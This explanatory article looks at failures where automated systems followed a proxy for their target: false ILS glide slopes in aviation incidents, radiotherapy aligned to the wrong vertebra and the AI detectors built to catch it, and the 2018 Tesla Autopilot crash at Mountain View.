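The height of a path above its antenna is the distance multiplied by the tangent of the angle:

height in feet = distance in nautical miles × 6,076 × tan(angle)

Two nautical miles out, a 3-degree path is about 640 feet high and a 9-degree path about 1,925 feet. A pilot who knows the distance and the height can tell them apart at once. The usual rule of thumb for a 3-degree path is 300 feet per nautical mile, or 600 feet at two miles.

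This check does not depend on the balance of the two tones, because the distance comes from a separate radio beacon or from satellite navigation and the height comes from air pressure. When the 747 levelled off 2.5 nautical miles from the runway, the rule gave 750 feet, but the aircraft was at about 1,345 feet. At capture, 27 seconds later, the rule gave 345 feet and the aircraft was still at the same height.

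The pilots had these numbers, but their distance reading came from a beacon 0.8 nautical miles short of the runway, so they would have had to add 0.8 before multiplying. They read out their height several times during the descent, but nobody compared it with the distance. The procedures required only one height check, at the start of the final descent, and the crew's chart did not mark that point. Boeing's training manual gave the 300-foot rule as a check for pilots who suspected a false glide slope, but pilots who see a centred needle or a green label have little reason to suspect one.

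### Apia: a needle centred everywhere

On the night of 29 July 2000, Air New Zealand flight 60, a Boeing 767 with 176 people on board, was approaching Faleolo airport near Apia, Samoa. The glideslope needle was centred and no warning flags showed, but the autopilot was flying the aircraft towards the ground several miles short of the runway.

This fault differed from the one at Bishkek. A technician had left in service a broken glide slope transmitter that sent the carrier without the steering signal. This makes the top of the fraction in the formula above zero, so the result is zero at every angle. The flight recorder showed "on glide slope" wherever the aircraft was within about 40 degrees of the runway's approach line.

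The technician had left the automatic monitor bypassed, so it could not shut down the transmitter, and the indicator in the control tower was out of order. Maintenance staff assumed that an aircraft would display warning flags if the signal was bad. Official notices had warned the pilots that nobody was monitoring the glide slope, and the captain asked a third pilot to keep listening to the ILS's Morse identification code. The code was correct throughout, but it only identifies the station and does not test the glide slope.

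Evidence independent of the glide slope exposed the error. The captain looked up, could not find the runway lights, and then noticed that the distance reading did not fit. The first officer saw the lights of a small island that looked much too high. The third pilot calculated how high the aircraft should have been. He multiplied seven nautical miles by 300 feet per mile, then subtracted 500 feet because the distance beacon was beyond the start of the runway. The result was 1,600 feet, but the altimeter read 700.

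The captain was already applying power when the other two called for a go-around. *ILS System Failure* (2002), a paper that New Zealand presented to ICAO, the UN's civil aviation organisation, puts the time from first doubt to action at under ten seconds. By then the aircraft had followed the false signal for about seven nautical miles. It came within 384 feet of the ground while still 5.5 nautical miles from the runway, and at its rate of descent it would have hit the ground in about 20 seconds. The airline calculated that the ground-proximity warning system on board would probably not have sounded until about 200 feet.

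On the second approach the needle was centred again. The crew ignored it, compared distance with height all the way down and landed safely.

### Eindhoven: an error that announced itself

A Boeing 737 approaching Eindhoven in the Netherlands on 31 May 2013 met the same kind of false slope as the Bishkek freighter, but its autopilot reacted differently. According to Schuurman (2016), *A global safety deficiency*, a tailwind had left the aircraft close to the runway and about 1,000 feet too high. At 1,060 feet, with 0.85 nautical miles to go, the autopilot captured the 9-degree signal and followed the "fly up" command. The nose rose to 24.5 degrees, the aircraft lost speed, and the control column shook to warn of an approaching stall. The pilots recovered and went around.

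The pilots already knew they were high, and the captain had said that a landing was unlikely, but the false capture became apparent only when the aircraft suddenly climbed. Checking the height against the distance would have revealed the problem much earlier, since an aircraft 0.85 nautical miles from the runway should be at about 255 feet. At Bishkek, the 747's inertial mode prevented this kind of violent pitch-up, and so removed the most obvious sign that something was wrong.

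The Dutch Safety Board followed up with flight tests, and the FAA measured two further antenna types in the United States. The tests showed that the commands always reverse at 9 degrees and sometimes at 6. Many pilots had believed that a false slope would still lead to the runway, only more steeply, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Factor of Interest* (2014). Routine inspections had not revealed the reversal because they do not cover angles above 5.25 degrees. In November 2013, more than three years before the Bishkek crash, the Board published a safety alert and recommended the distance and height check.

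### Sydney: a warning and a slow response

A taxiing aircraft can also bend a glide slope by reflecting its radio waves. *Descent below glideslope involving Boeing 767, VH-XQU, near Sydney Airport* (2026), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes a case from 10 September 2025. A Boeing 767 freighter was approaching Sydney in cloud to practise an automatic landing when two Airbus A380s, one after the other, moved through the area in front of the glide slope antenna.

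The interference shifted the apparent slope about 300 feet below the true one, so the autopilot captured the false slope too early and lowered the nose. It then detected the bad signal and, like the 747's autopilot, changed to a mode that relied on inertial data. This time it held a steep descent of about 1,650 feet a minute. Nothing directly indicated the change until the amber caution appeared 15 seconds later, at 3,730 feet.

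The first officer, who was flying, saw the caution and realised the aircraft was no longer on the glide slope. He left the autopilot on for another minute while the two pilots, thinking they had time, discussed and prepared a different kind of approach. A relief pilot read out distances and the heights the chart required, said the aircraft was too low and asked them to slow the descent. When the aircraft was at 2,200 feet, an automatic radar warning appeared on the air traffic controller's screen.

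The first officer disconnected the autopilot before the controller's message reached him. The aircraft levelled off at 1,700 feet, about 1,000 feet below the glide slope and 8.6 nautical miles from the runway. It sank another 150 feet before the crew went around, 93 seconds after the caution. The cross-check and the caution had both exposed the error well before the go-around, but neither disconnected the autopilot, and the pilots were slow to do so.

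All three pilots believed that controllers were keeping other aircraft away from the antenna. Controllers had to do so only in worse weather, when the cloud base was at or below 600 feet or visibility was 2,000 metres or less. The tower would have told the pilots that the area was unprotected, but they had not yet changed to its frequency. Their chart warned of false indications when an aircraft was near that taxiway.

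### Rare events or rare reports

Soon after the Apia incident, a Boeing safety pilot estimated that false "on glide slope" indications led to about two incidents a year, Learmount reported from a seminar in Geneva. Later searches suggest that such estimates depend heavily on who is looking. The Dutch investigators found four more sudden pitch-ups in European records and 19 in a US database. Schuurman explains that the original reports lacked detail and were filed under other causes, such as human factors. Airlines' safety systems detect statistical trends, and a few scattered reports did not form one.

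The ATSB's database had no identifiable case of glide slope interference at Sydney after 2017. Then the freighter's operator asked its pilots to report any they noticed. Nine reports came in between November 2025 and March 2026, all for the same runway. Each time, a large aircraft was waiting at the same holding point or moving from it onto the runway. No other airline reported any interference between January 2025 and January 2026, although the same signal was available to them.

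### Changes to the autopilot

In April 2020, two months after the Bishkek report, the FAA's *Navigation* (2020) warned operators of five Boeing aircraft families about erroneous autopilot guidance during ILS approaches. The bulletin was advisory because the FAA did not consider the problem an unsafe condition that would justify a mandatory order. In November 2021, Boeing described the 15-second delay in a bulletin in the 767's operations manual. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) requires new autopilot software for certain 777s. A disturbed glide slope had caused one of these aircraft to descend too fast, and pilots who disconnected the autopilot might still follow misleading guidance on their displays.

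Boeing plans to release new software for the 767 in 2027, which the ATSB says is not a direct response to the Sydney event. The software will make false captures less likely and limit the descent angle in the inertial mode to 3.25 degrees. After 15 seconds in that mode, it will replace the landing label with "NO AUTOLAND". Ten seconds later, if the aircraft is still above 500 feet, it will disconnect the autopilot and hand control to the pilots, rather than rely on a caution they can overlook.

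The 3.25-degree limit would have made the Sydney descent gentler but would have changed little at Bishkek, where the path was already close to 3 degrees. The automatic disconnection might have mattered more there. With the same logic, the 747's autopilot would have disconnected at about 01:16:17, at roughly 850 feet, some 50 seconds before the captain ordered the go-around. Neither would have helped at Apia, where the faulty signal was perfectly steady and the autopilot had no interference to detect. The crew there needed to check their height against their distance to find the error.

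## Radiotherapy aligned to the neighbouring vertebra

Radiotherapy kills cancer cells with high-energy radiation. The machine's beams cross at a fixed point in the room, and staff move the patient until the tumour is at that point. For tumours in the chest and abdomen, they often use the spine as a landmark, and occasionally they or their software align the patient to the wrong vertebra. The machine then delivers its dose precisely, but two centimetres or more from where it should go.

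### How staff position a patient

Luximon (2024), in *Consolidating the Safety of Cone-Beam Computed Tomography Guided Radiotherapy*, describes the usual procedure.

1. Planning scan. The patient has a CT scan, which gives a three-dimensional X-ray image. Radiation therapists, the staff who operate the machines, mark the patient's skin so that they can reproduce the position later. A radiation oncologist outlines the tumour on the scan, and specialists plan beams that reach it while sparing nearby organs.
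2. Setup scan. At each session the therapists position the patient and take a new scan on the treatment table. Many clinics use cone-beam CT, which takes between 30 seconds and two minutes.
3. Registration. Software, or a therapist working by hand, moves one scan over the other until they match.
4. Approval. The therapists check the match. Some clinics also require a physicist or the oncologist to approve it.
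5. Shift. The table moves by the distance that the match implies, and treatment begins.

The target is the tumour, and the proxy is whatever part of the body the match brings to the point where the beams cross. Luximon notes that these systems include no tool to assess the match and alert the therapist to a gross error. Clinics can limit how far the table may be from its expected position, but this does not check the match itself.

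### Why the wrong vertebra can match

A vertebra in the chest is about 20 millimetres tall and looks much like the ones above and below it. If the setup scan is one vertebra too high, each bone lies over its neighbour and the spine still looks continuous. Staff at Amiens University Hospital say that "nothing looks more like a rib than a neighbouring rib" in *Patient repositioning imaging* (Isambert, 2018), a bulletin from the French nuclear safety regulator.

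Registration software gives each possible position a similarity score. A common one is mutual information, which measures how well the brightness of a point in one scan predicts the brightness of the same point in the other:

MI = Σ p(a, b) × log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of points that have brightness a in the planning scan and b in the setup scan, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares in each scan separately. The score rises when bone in one scan overlaps bone in the other, whether or not they are the same vertebra.

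The size of the field of view, the region the software compares, makes a large difference. In this invented example, similarity runs from 0 to 1. Bone fills 90% of the small field and 30% of the large one, and organs fill the rest.

| Match | Bone | Organs | Small field | Large field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right vertebra | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Neighbouring vertebra | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

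The large field separates the two matches much better, although the right match scores lower in it because organs change shape from day to day. The wrong match in the small field scores higher than the right match in the large one, so a high score does not prove that the target is right, as was also true of the football camera. Software that searches only near the patient's starting position may also stop at the neighbouring vertebra without trying the right one.

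Tight tolerances do not solve this problem, because they only limit the distance from the chosen match, and a patient could meet them while aligned to the wrong vertebra. *Clinical Workflow of Spine Stereotactic Radiotherapy and Radiosurgery* (2026) describes a clinic that first uses X-rays to align patients to within 0.7 millimetres and 0.8 degrees. The clinic then takes a cone-beam scan and flat X-ray images, which help confirm that it has the right vertebra, and the physician verifies the final alignment.

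Neylon, Luximon and colleagues point out in *Proof-of-concept study of artificial intelligence-assisted review of CBCT image guidance* (2023) that most registration tools on treatment machines rely on similarity measures such as mutual information, so these tools add little as a second layer of safety.

### A near miss and a missed vertebra

The American Society for Radiation Oncology's *Wrong Vertebral Body Alignment Using Auto-Registration for SBRT* describes a near miss reported to a US incident-learning system. The patient was having stereotactic body radiation therapy (SBRT) to the lower spine, a treatment that delivers radiation in a few large doses. The therapists lined the patient up by skin marks and took a cone-beam scan. They then ran automatic registration with a small field of view that focused on bone, and the software matched the wrong vertebra.

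The therapists and a physicist approved the match and called the radiation oncologist to the machine. The bones seemed well aligned, but the oncologist saw that the surrounding organs differed from those in the planning scan. The oncologist asked whether the alignment was off by one vertebra, and the team corrected the alignment and treated the right place.

The oncologist's check worked because it used the organs, which were mostly outside the software's small field. Those who gave the earlier approvals probably relied on the same bones that the software had mismatched. ASTRO lists confirmation bias as a contributing factor and recommends that each person review the images independently, using a field wide enough to count vertebrae from a landmark such as the top of the hip bone.

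The table's position was another clue. After correcting the match, the team noticed that the table had needed to move 3.5 centimetres from the skin-mark position to reach the right vertebra. The marks were on skin that could move. ASTRO lists the failure to investigate a large table shift as another contributing factor. But a large shift shows only that the marks and the match give different positions, and in this case even the correct match required one.

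*REX 3* (2022), a report by Belgium's nuclear regulator, AFCN, describes the case of a patient who was due to receive five doses of 8 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) to the seventh vertebra of the chest. At the second session, staff matched the scans incorrectly and treated the wrong vertebra. They did not call the on-call physician, although the clinic's protocol required it. The attending physician found the error the following evening during a routine review of the images.

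By then nobody could fully correct the error. The medical physicist considered adding a session, but the misplaced dose overlapped with the intended vertebra, and another session would have given the spinal cord more radiation than it can tolerate. At each of the last three sessions, the therapists called a physician to look at the scans.

Such errors can also last more than one session. In *Development and interinstitutional validation of an automatic vertebral-body misalignment error detector*, Luximon, Ritter and colleagues (2022) cite a US spine treatment in which automatic registration was off by 3 centimetres for the first two of five sessions. At the third, the therapists realised something was wrong and called a physicist.

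The French regulator received 40 reports of misidentified vertebrae between 2015 and 2017, even though it had warned clinics about the problem in 2014. All 40 involved at least one session delivered several centimetres too high or too low, and 17 involved more than one. Radiographers detected 22 of the errors, oncologists 16 and physicists two. The oncologists often found them when reviewing the images at the end of the day or on the next day.

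Thirty-six of the 40 cases involved flat images and four involved three-dimensional scans. The bulletin does not give the number of treatments that used each method, so these counts cannot show which is safer. Clinics blamed small fields of view, poor image quality and the need to get patients in pain off the table quickly. They also mentioned misplaced confidence in automatic registration.

Amiens now fixes a mask holder to the same point on the table for every spine patient. This makes the table's expected position more reliable, so radiographers have less reason to override the warning when the table is outside its limits. At the Léon Bérard cancer centre in Lyon, staff run automatic registration over an area large enough to include distinctive bones. They check the result zoomed out before zooming in on the tumour, and two radiographers must agree.

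### An audit of 17,612 alignments

In *Results of an AI-Based Image Review System to Detect Patient Misalignment Errors*, Luximon, Neylon and colleagues (2024) searched the stored scans of two US academic hospitals, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU), for errors missing from incident reports.

The researchers built a detector from three neural networks, one for the head and neck, one for the chest and abdomen, and one for the pelvis. Each network compares three slices of the planning scan with the matching slices of the setup scan and produces a misalignment score from 0 to 1. The training and test scans came from 680 patients. Real errors were too rare to train on, so the researchers simulated them. For the chest and abdomen, they moved the setup scan up or down by one vertebra and matched the bones as closely as they could, to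 imitate a mistake that staff might overlook. For the other regions, they shifted the scan by 10 millimetres.

The detector flagged an alignment if its score was above a high threshold, set to catch at least 90% of the simulated errors. It also flagged scores between that threshold and a much lower one if they were also more than 10,000 times those from the same patient's neighbouring sessions. Two physicists with more than 15 years' experience judged the flagged cases, and counted an error when the target was more than about a centimetre out of place.

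The search covered 11,747 alignments from UCLA in 2016 and 2017 and 5,865 from VCU in 2021 and 2022. The detector flagged 1,362 of the 17,612, or 7.7%. Seven were real errors, all off by one vertebra. The hospitals already knew about three and had never reported the other four. At about three minutes per alignment, reviewing the flagged cases took 68 hours, compared with an estimated 880 hours for all 17,612.

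The seven errors occurred during the treatment of four patients. In the table, "dose received" is the minimum dose that reached 95% of the target in a misaligned session.

| Treatment | Misaligned sessions | Distance | Dose prescribed per session | Dose received | Reported before the audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abdomen | 1 of 25 | 2.4 cm | 3.5 Gy | 1.35 Gy | No |
| Stomach | 3 of 21 | 2.2–2.5 cm | 1.8 Gy | 1.00 Gy | No |
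| Lung | 1 of 4 | 2.1 cm | 12.5 Gy | 0.13 Gy | Yes |
| Spine | 2 of 25 | 1.85–2.1 cm | 1.8 Gy | 0.22 Gy | Yes |

The lung patient's target received almost no radiation in one of only four sessions, so the total was 37.5 gray instead of 50. In the stomach treatment, the misplaced beams gave the heart a considerable dose. In every case, the people who approved the alignment missed the error. At least two people, including a physician, had reviewed the lung alignment, and in some of the cases staff had used two kinds of imaging.

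All seven errors were silent in the sense that the equipment had no tool to warn staff about a bad match. The hospitals had reports of only three of the errors, or two of the four cases when counted by patient, although these numbers are small.

The audit lists the abdominal patient's error among four that escaped the hospitals' safety and quality checks. Luximon's dissertation adds that the patient's physician learned of the problem the next day and left an alert asking staff to call before the next treatment, but nobody filed an incident report.

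### How far to trust the rate

Seven errors in 17,612 alignments is a rate of 0.04%, or about one in 2,500. Luximon and colleagues give a margin of 0.02 percentage points either way, calculated as if the errors were independent. Three of the seven involved the same patient, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The error rate also depends on which treatments are counted. Matching to the neighbouring vertebra is mainly a danger in the chest and abdomen, but most of the alignments were of the head, neck or pelvis. If all seven errors were among the 5,112 alignments that the software assigned to the chest and abdomen, the rate there was 0.14%, or about one in 730.

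The count of seven is a minimum, because the physicists looked only at flagged alignments and could not find any error that the detector missed. Finding all three known errors is encouraging, but a detector that caught only 60% of errors would still find all three about a fifth of the time. Both hospitals are also well resourced, and clinics with fewer staff may make more mistakes.

The audit examined the final alignment before the beam was switched on, whether the software had produced it or a therapist had set it by hand. When the match was off by one vertebra, the software may have chosen the wrong vertebra and people approved it, or a person may have chosen it. The error rate therefore describes the whole process and does not measure the reliability of automatic registration.

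*Automated detection of vertebral body misalignments* (2024) separately searched treatments at one institution from 2011 to 2021 that used flat X-ray images. It found off-by-one errors at a rate of 0.044% per session, including one that nobody had reported. This rate agrees with the audit, but the agreement is weak because the uncertainty range runs from 0.0022% to 0.21%.

### One real error in 195 flags

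The 1,362 flags contained seven errors, or one in about 195. A detector can perform well in tests and still produce mostly false alarms when the errors it looks for are rare. The chance that a flag is real is

P(error | flag) = (s × p) / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

where p is the share of alignments that are wrong, s is the detector's sensitivity and f is the share of sound alignments that it flags. With p at 0.04%, f has much more influence than s. The first row below is the audit. The others assume the same seven errors and a sensitivity of 95%.

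| Share of sound alignments flagged | False alarms in 17,612 alignments | False alarms per real error caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.7% | 1,355 | 194 |
| 1% | 176 | 26 |
| 0.1% | 18 | 3 |
| 0.04% | 7 | 1 |

In a later audit, 194 false alarms per error is acceptable because each takes a physicist about three minutes to check and no patient is waiting. A live alarm would stop a treatment while the patient lay on the table, perhaps in pain. At that rate, staff would have good reason to expect each new alarm to be false, and might dismiss a real one.

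In their 2022 study, Luximon and colleagues chose a threshold for live use that would flag no more than 1% of correct alignments. They estimated that this would cause about one false alarm per treatment machine per week, which they thought clinics would accept. At that threshold, the best version of the detector caught 95% of simulated errors. It took 58 seconds to fetch the images from the hospital's database and 6.8 seconds to analyse them.

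The audit suggests that both figures were optimistic. In tests, the high threshold for the chest and abdomen flagged 1.2% of sound alignments. On the hospitals' own records it flagged 336 of 5,112 alignments, so the false-alarm rate was about 6.5%, more than five times the rate in tests. The threshold also caught only five of the seven real errors, or 71%. The hospitals already knew about the two errors it missed, and only the jump in the patient's score exposed them. A live detector could compare a session with earlier ones but not later ones, so it would have nothing to compare with at the first session.

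Many false alarms occurred because patients had turned slightly or lost weight, tumours had shrunk, or bladders and bowels had filled differently. In three sessions of one liver treatment, the spine was misaligned by one vertebra, but the treatment area was reasonably aligned. The patient's lung had collapsed since the planning scan, which may have contributed to the difference. Because the spine is only a stand-in for the tumour, a detector that checks the spine can correctly identify misaligned vertebrae and still be wrong to flag the treatment.

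### Detectors in clinical use

Neylon and colleagues and Luximon's dissertation both describe plans for a live version that would block the beam when it detected a possible misalignment. The operator would have to correct the alignment or acknowledge the warning before continuing. The warning would go to the people who had just approved the match, so they would need a reason to look again. Neylon and colleagues' prototype can display a heat map of the areas that contributed most to the score, which might draw attention to an organ or bone that does not line up.

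In the group's latest published trial, *Pilot Clinical Implementation and Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision Support Tool*, Luximon, Pijanowski and colleagues used a different detector at UCLA between November 2025 and February 2026. It uses a network trained to fill in missing parts of scans, and scores how much the planning scan, the daily scan and the network's reconstruction differ. The detector ran every night, and physicists still reviewed the most unusual treatments the day after they were given.

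The detector flagged 182 of 2,881 sessions (6%), and the physicists found no gross misalignment. At the audit's rate, they could have expected to find about one, and the chance of finding none was roughly one in three, so the trial is weak evidence of whether the detector would catch a wrong vertebra. In earlier tests on known and simulated errors, the detector had to flag 26% of correctly aligned cases to catch 95% of the errors. The physicians and physicists in the trial reviewed a much smaller share of cases and probably accepted a lower sensitivity in exchange.

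The trial did find other problems. Physicists referred three patients to physicians because the patients' anatomy had changed, and two of them had their treatment adjusted. Over the same period, physicians changed three other treatment plans because of tumour growth that the detector had not flagged.

Next-day review can stop an error from being repeated, though it cannot undo a dose already delivered. In the audit, one patient had three misaligned stomach sessions and another had two misaligned spine sessions. A check after each patient's first misaligned session might have prevented the rest. It would have helped the lung patient much less, since a single session accounted for a quarter of the prescribed dose.

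*A prospectively deployed deep learning-enabled automated quality assurance tool* (Kehayias, Bontempi et al., 2025) describes software that can check a treatment plan before the patient is on the table. It labels every vertebra in the planning scan, calculates the dose to each and emails staff about possible mistakes. On past cases, it caught one treatment of the wrong part of the spine and three near misses. Over 15 months of clinical use, it reviewed 520 cases and flagged 49. Six of the flags were for documentation errors, and the other 43 were for unusual anatomy that the clinicians already knew about.

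That is about one useful flag in eight, a far better ratio than the audit's, though documentation errors are less serious than misdirected beams. A false alarm at this stage takes some staff time but does not interrupt treatment. The software checks only the plan, so it would not detect an error if the plan named the right vertebra but the daily scan was matched to the one next to it.

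## A car that steered by the wrong lane line

Lane-keeping software is meant to keep a car in the lane the driver wants, and its proxy for that lane is the space between two painted lines it detects. On the morning of 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X in Mountain View, California, drifted out of its lane, centred itself between the lines around a triangle of empty pavement, and accelerated into the barrier at the far end. The crash killed the driver, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple employee.

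Huang was using Autopilot, Tesla's name for two functions working together. Autosteer keeps the car in a lane, and adaptive cruise control holds a set speed but slows down behind other vehicles. The driver has to supervise both.

### The last eight seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, describes the road in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*. Highway 101 has six southbound lanes here. The far-left lane exits to State Route 85, and Huang was in the next lane, which stays on Highway 101. Where the two lanes separate, white lines mark a "gore area", a triangle of pavement that widens towards a concrete barrier. The line on the right side of the gore is also the left edge of Huang's lane, and it was in poor condition.

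The timeline combines the car's log data from *NTSB Investigations Addressing ADAS Technologies* (Poland, 2022) with details of the lane tracking from *Tesla crash* (Wagman, 2020).

| Seconds before impact | Distance to barrier | Speed | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.9 | 748 ft | 64.3 mph | The Tesla is following a vehicle about 84 feet ahead. |
| 5.9 | 560 ft | 64.1 mph | Autosteer turns the wheel 5.6 degrees left, towards the gore. The car detects no hands on the wheel. |
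| About 5 | | | The software loses the lane lines and begins to follow lines to the left. |
| 3.9 | 375 ft | 61.9 mph | The cruise control no longer detects a vehicle ahead and starts to accelerate. |
| About 3.5 | | | The software finds a "high-confidence" line on the right. The car is near the middle of the gore. |
| 0 | 0 | 70.8 mph | The car hits the barrier's crash cushion. |

Huang had set the cruise control to 75 mph. CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today’s ADAS Systems* (2020) reports that the collision warning gave no alert, the automatic emergency brakes did not activate, and Huang neither braked nor steered away. The acceleration in the last four seconds increased the car's kinetic energy at impact by about 31%, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

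An attentive driver had time to act. By a rough calculation, a driver who noticed the problem 3.9 seconds before impact, took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard on dry pavement would have needed a little over 300 feet to stop. The car was 375 feet from the point of impact. Steering back into the lane would have taken less room.

The crash cushion should have absorbed some of the impact, but a Toyota Prius had crushed it 11 days earlier. The Prius driver, who was going more than 75 mph, survived with a broken finger and a small tear in the aorta. According to the NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019), the highway patrol did not report the damage. Road maintenance workers found the damage on 20 March and put out cones and a barricade, but replaced the cushion only after Huang's death. Vehicles had hit the cushion at least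 five times in the three years before his crash, so people without Autopilot also went wrong there, although the NTSB does not give the causes of those crashes.

### How lane keeping selects its lines

Lane-keeping software generally looks for painted lines in the camera image, estimates how reliable each one is, and selects one on each side of the car. It then steers to correct the car's distance from the middle:

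offset = (distance to left line − distance to right line) / 2

Suppose a lane is 12 feet wide and the car is in the middle. The car is 6 feet from each line, so the offset is zero. A gore, 6 feet wide at this point, lies to the left of the lane. If the software misses the worn line between the lane and the gore, it may select the line on the gore's far side, which is 12 feet from the car. The offset then becomes (12 − 6)/2, or 3 feet, and the car steers left even though it was already centered.

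Further on, the gore has widened to 12 feet and the car is inside it. The worn line is now on the car's right. If the software detects it there, both distances are 6 feet and the offset is zero, just as it would be in the middle of the lane. A check on lane width could catch the mistake at the first point, where the apparent lane is 18 feet wide, but not at the second, where the width is normal.

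These dimensions are invented, but the NTSB's findings fit the general pattern. The Tesla ended up nearly centred between the two 8-inch-wide lines of the gore. The "high-confidence" line on its right should have been on its left. The confidence score was high because the line was real, but the score could not show that the car was on the wrong side of it.

It is less clear why the car began to steer left. Wagman reports that NTSB staff told the Board they could not identify the exact reason, but that the likely cause was a combination of faded lines, bright sunshine on the cameras and the vehicle ahead. The steering began 5.9 seconds before impact, but the software apparently tracked both lines of the correct lane until about 5 seconds before. If those times are accurate, losing the lines cannot fully explain the turn.

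The vehicle ahead could have provided an independent check. When a cruise control stops detecting the vehicle it has been following, either that vehicle has moved out of the way and the car should accelerate, or the car has left its lane and should warn the driver. The Tesla accelerated, although it had just steered left and lost its lane lines, which made a lane departure much the more likely explanation.

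Huang's family told investigators that on earlier trips the car had often steered towards the gore at the same place, and that he had complained about it to his wife and brother. The NTSB examined 15 days of the car's logs and found one similar event (Wagman, 2020, *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?*). On 27 February, Autosteer turned the wheel 6 degrees towards the gore, and two seconds later the wheel turned back the other way. The car detected Huang's hands on the wheel that time. This event supports the family's account but doesn't show how often the problem happened. Software that recorded where drivers had to correct the steering might have flagged the location.

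### Why the car did not brake

The collision system was a separate runtime monitor, so in principle it could have stopped the car even after Autosteer chose the wrong lines. Poland lists the car's inability to recognise the damaged crash cushion among the causes of difficulty. She also notes, about trucks in a different crash, that manufacturers design forward collision systems to prevent rear-end crashes. That focus probably limited the system here too, since a crushed cushion in front of a concrete wall looks little like the back of a vehicle.

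Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, pointed out in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Tesla Autopilot System Warned Driver to Put Hands on Wheel* that the car's radar must have detected the cushion, which reflects radio waves strongly. But radar also detects signs, bridges and guardrails, and a car that braked for all of them would be dangerous to drive behind. The software therefore has to ignore many echoes, and it may ignore a real barrier.

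Five days before Huang's crash, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian after its developers made a similar compromise. The car's sensors detected her about six seconds before impact, and its software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle and then a bicycle. Uber had delayed emergency braking in case of false alarms and relied on the human operator to act. The operator steered less than a second before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

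Tesla later added software that used the cameras to estimate how far the drivable space ahead extended. It could sound a chime and brake as the car approached the end of that space, even if it did not recognise the obstacle. It gave up to 2.5 seconds of warning, which for Huang's car would have been about 250 feet. Hard braking could in principle have stopped the car in that distance, though Tesla intended the feature mainly to alert drivers and make crashes less severe.

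Free space can also mislead an automated car. In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a trailer crossing the road in Delray Beach, Florida, at 69 mph, killing the car's driver. The car's sensors did not detect the trailer, and Poland lists the open space underneath it as one of the difficulties.

### What a steering wheel can measure

Autopilot monitored Huang's attention indirectly, by measuring torque, the turning force his hands applied to the steering wheel. A driver who watches the road with a light grip may apply too little force for the sensor to detect, while a driver who looks at a phone can pass the check if one hand pulls on the wheel. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes measures attention more directly, although people can look at a road without taking it in.

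Autopilot had been on continuously for 18 minutes and 55 seconds when the car crashed. It detected no torque on the steering wheel for 34.4% of that time, or about six and a half minutes. It gave two visual alerts and one audible alert, as IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* also notes. All three came more than 15 minutes before the crash, according to The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating at Time of Fatal Mountain View* (2018). They concerned Huang's hands, not the gore. The car gave no alert in the last six seconds, when it detected no hands on the wheel.

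Tesla changed the timing of these alerts after the crash. The new software would show a visual alert after 60 seconds without detecting hands at 25 mph, and after 10 seconds at 90 mph. At the speed of Huang's car, six seconds without detected hands would still have been too short to trigger an alert. A new audible warning was more useful. It would sound if the driver's hands were off the wheel when the software no longer recognised a lane. At Mountain View, this might have happened about five seconds before impact. A second and a half later, the software had found the gore's lines and would again have had what looked like a valid lane.

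### How drivers supervise Autopilot

A person watching a system that is nearly always right has little to do. Suppose a car makes a dangerous steering error once in 1,000 trips. Someone who drives it to and from work 250 days a year would encounter one about every two years, and could stop paying attention for months without consequences. Each uneventful trip would seem to confirm that the car did not need watching.

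The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, examined how drivers behaved before Autopilot crashes. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially reported to be in use. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators had enough video and log data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact.

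| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. Yet when investigators examined drivers' responses in 135 incidents, 82% of drivers had braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% had steered that late or not at all. The drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing engagement, which is strong evidence that the torque check did not ensure attention.

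These figures do not show how often drivers fail to supervise Autopilot, because the investigators studied crashes and could not count the times a driver noticed a hazard and took over. Inattentive drivers are bound to be more common among people who crashed than among drivers in general. The analysis also did not compare these drivers with similar drivers who had no automation, some of whom also look at their phones. NHTSA did compare Autopilot's design with other manufacturers' systems, and concluded that Tesla combined unusually permissive automation with a weak check on the driver.

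Autopilot resisted manual steering, and a driver who steered hard enough turned Autosteer off. Other manufacturers' systems paused lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically. In 55 of the 446 crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the driver appeared to have turned Autosteer off without realising it while the cruise control stayed on. Forty-three of those crashes happened within five seconds of Autosteer turning off.

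### Responsibility for the Mountain View crash

According to the NTSB's finding of probable cause, Autopilot steered the car into the gore because of the system's limitations, and Huang did not respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on the automation. The Board also found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers had contributed to his complacency, and that the unrepaired cushion had made his injuries worse.

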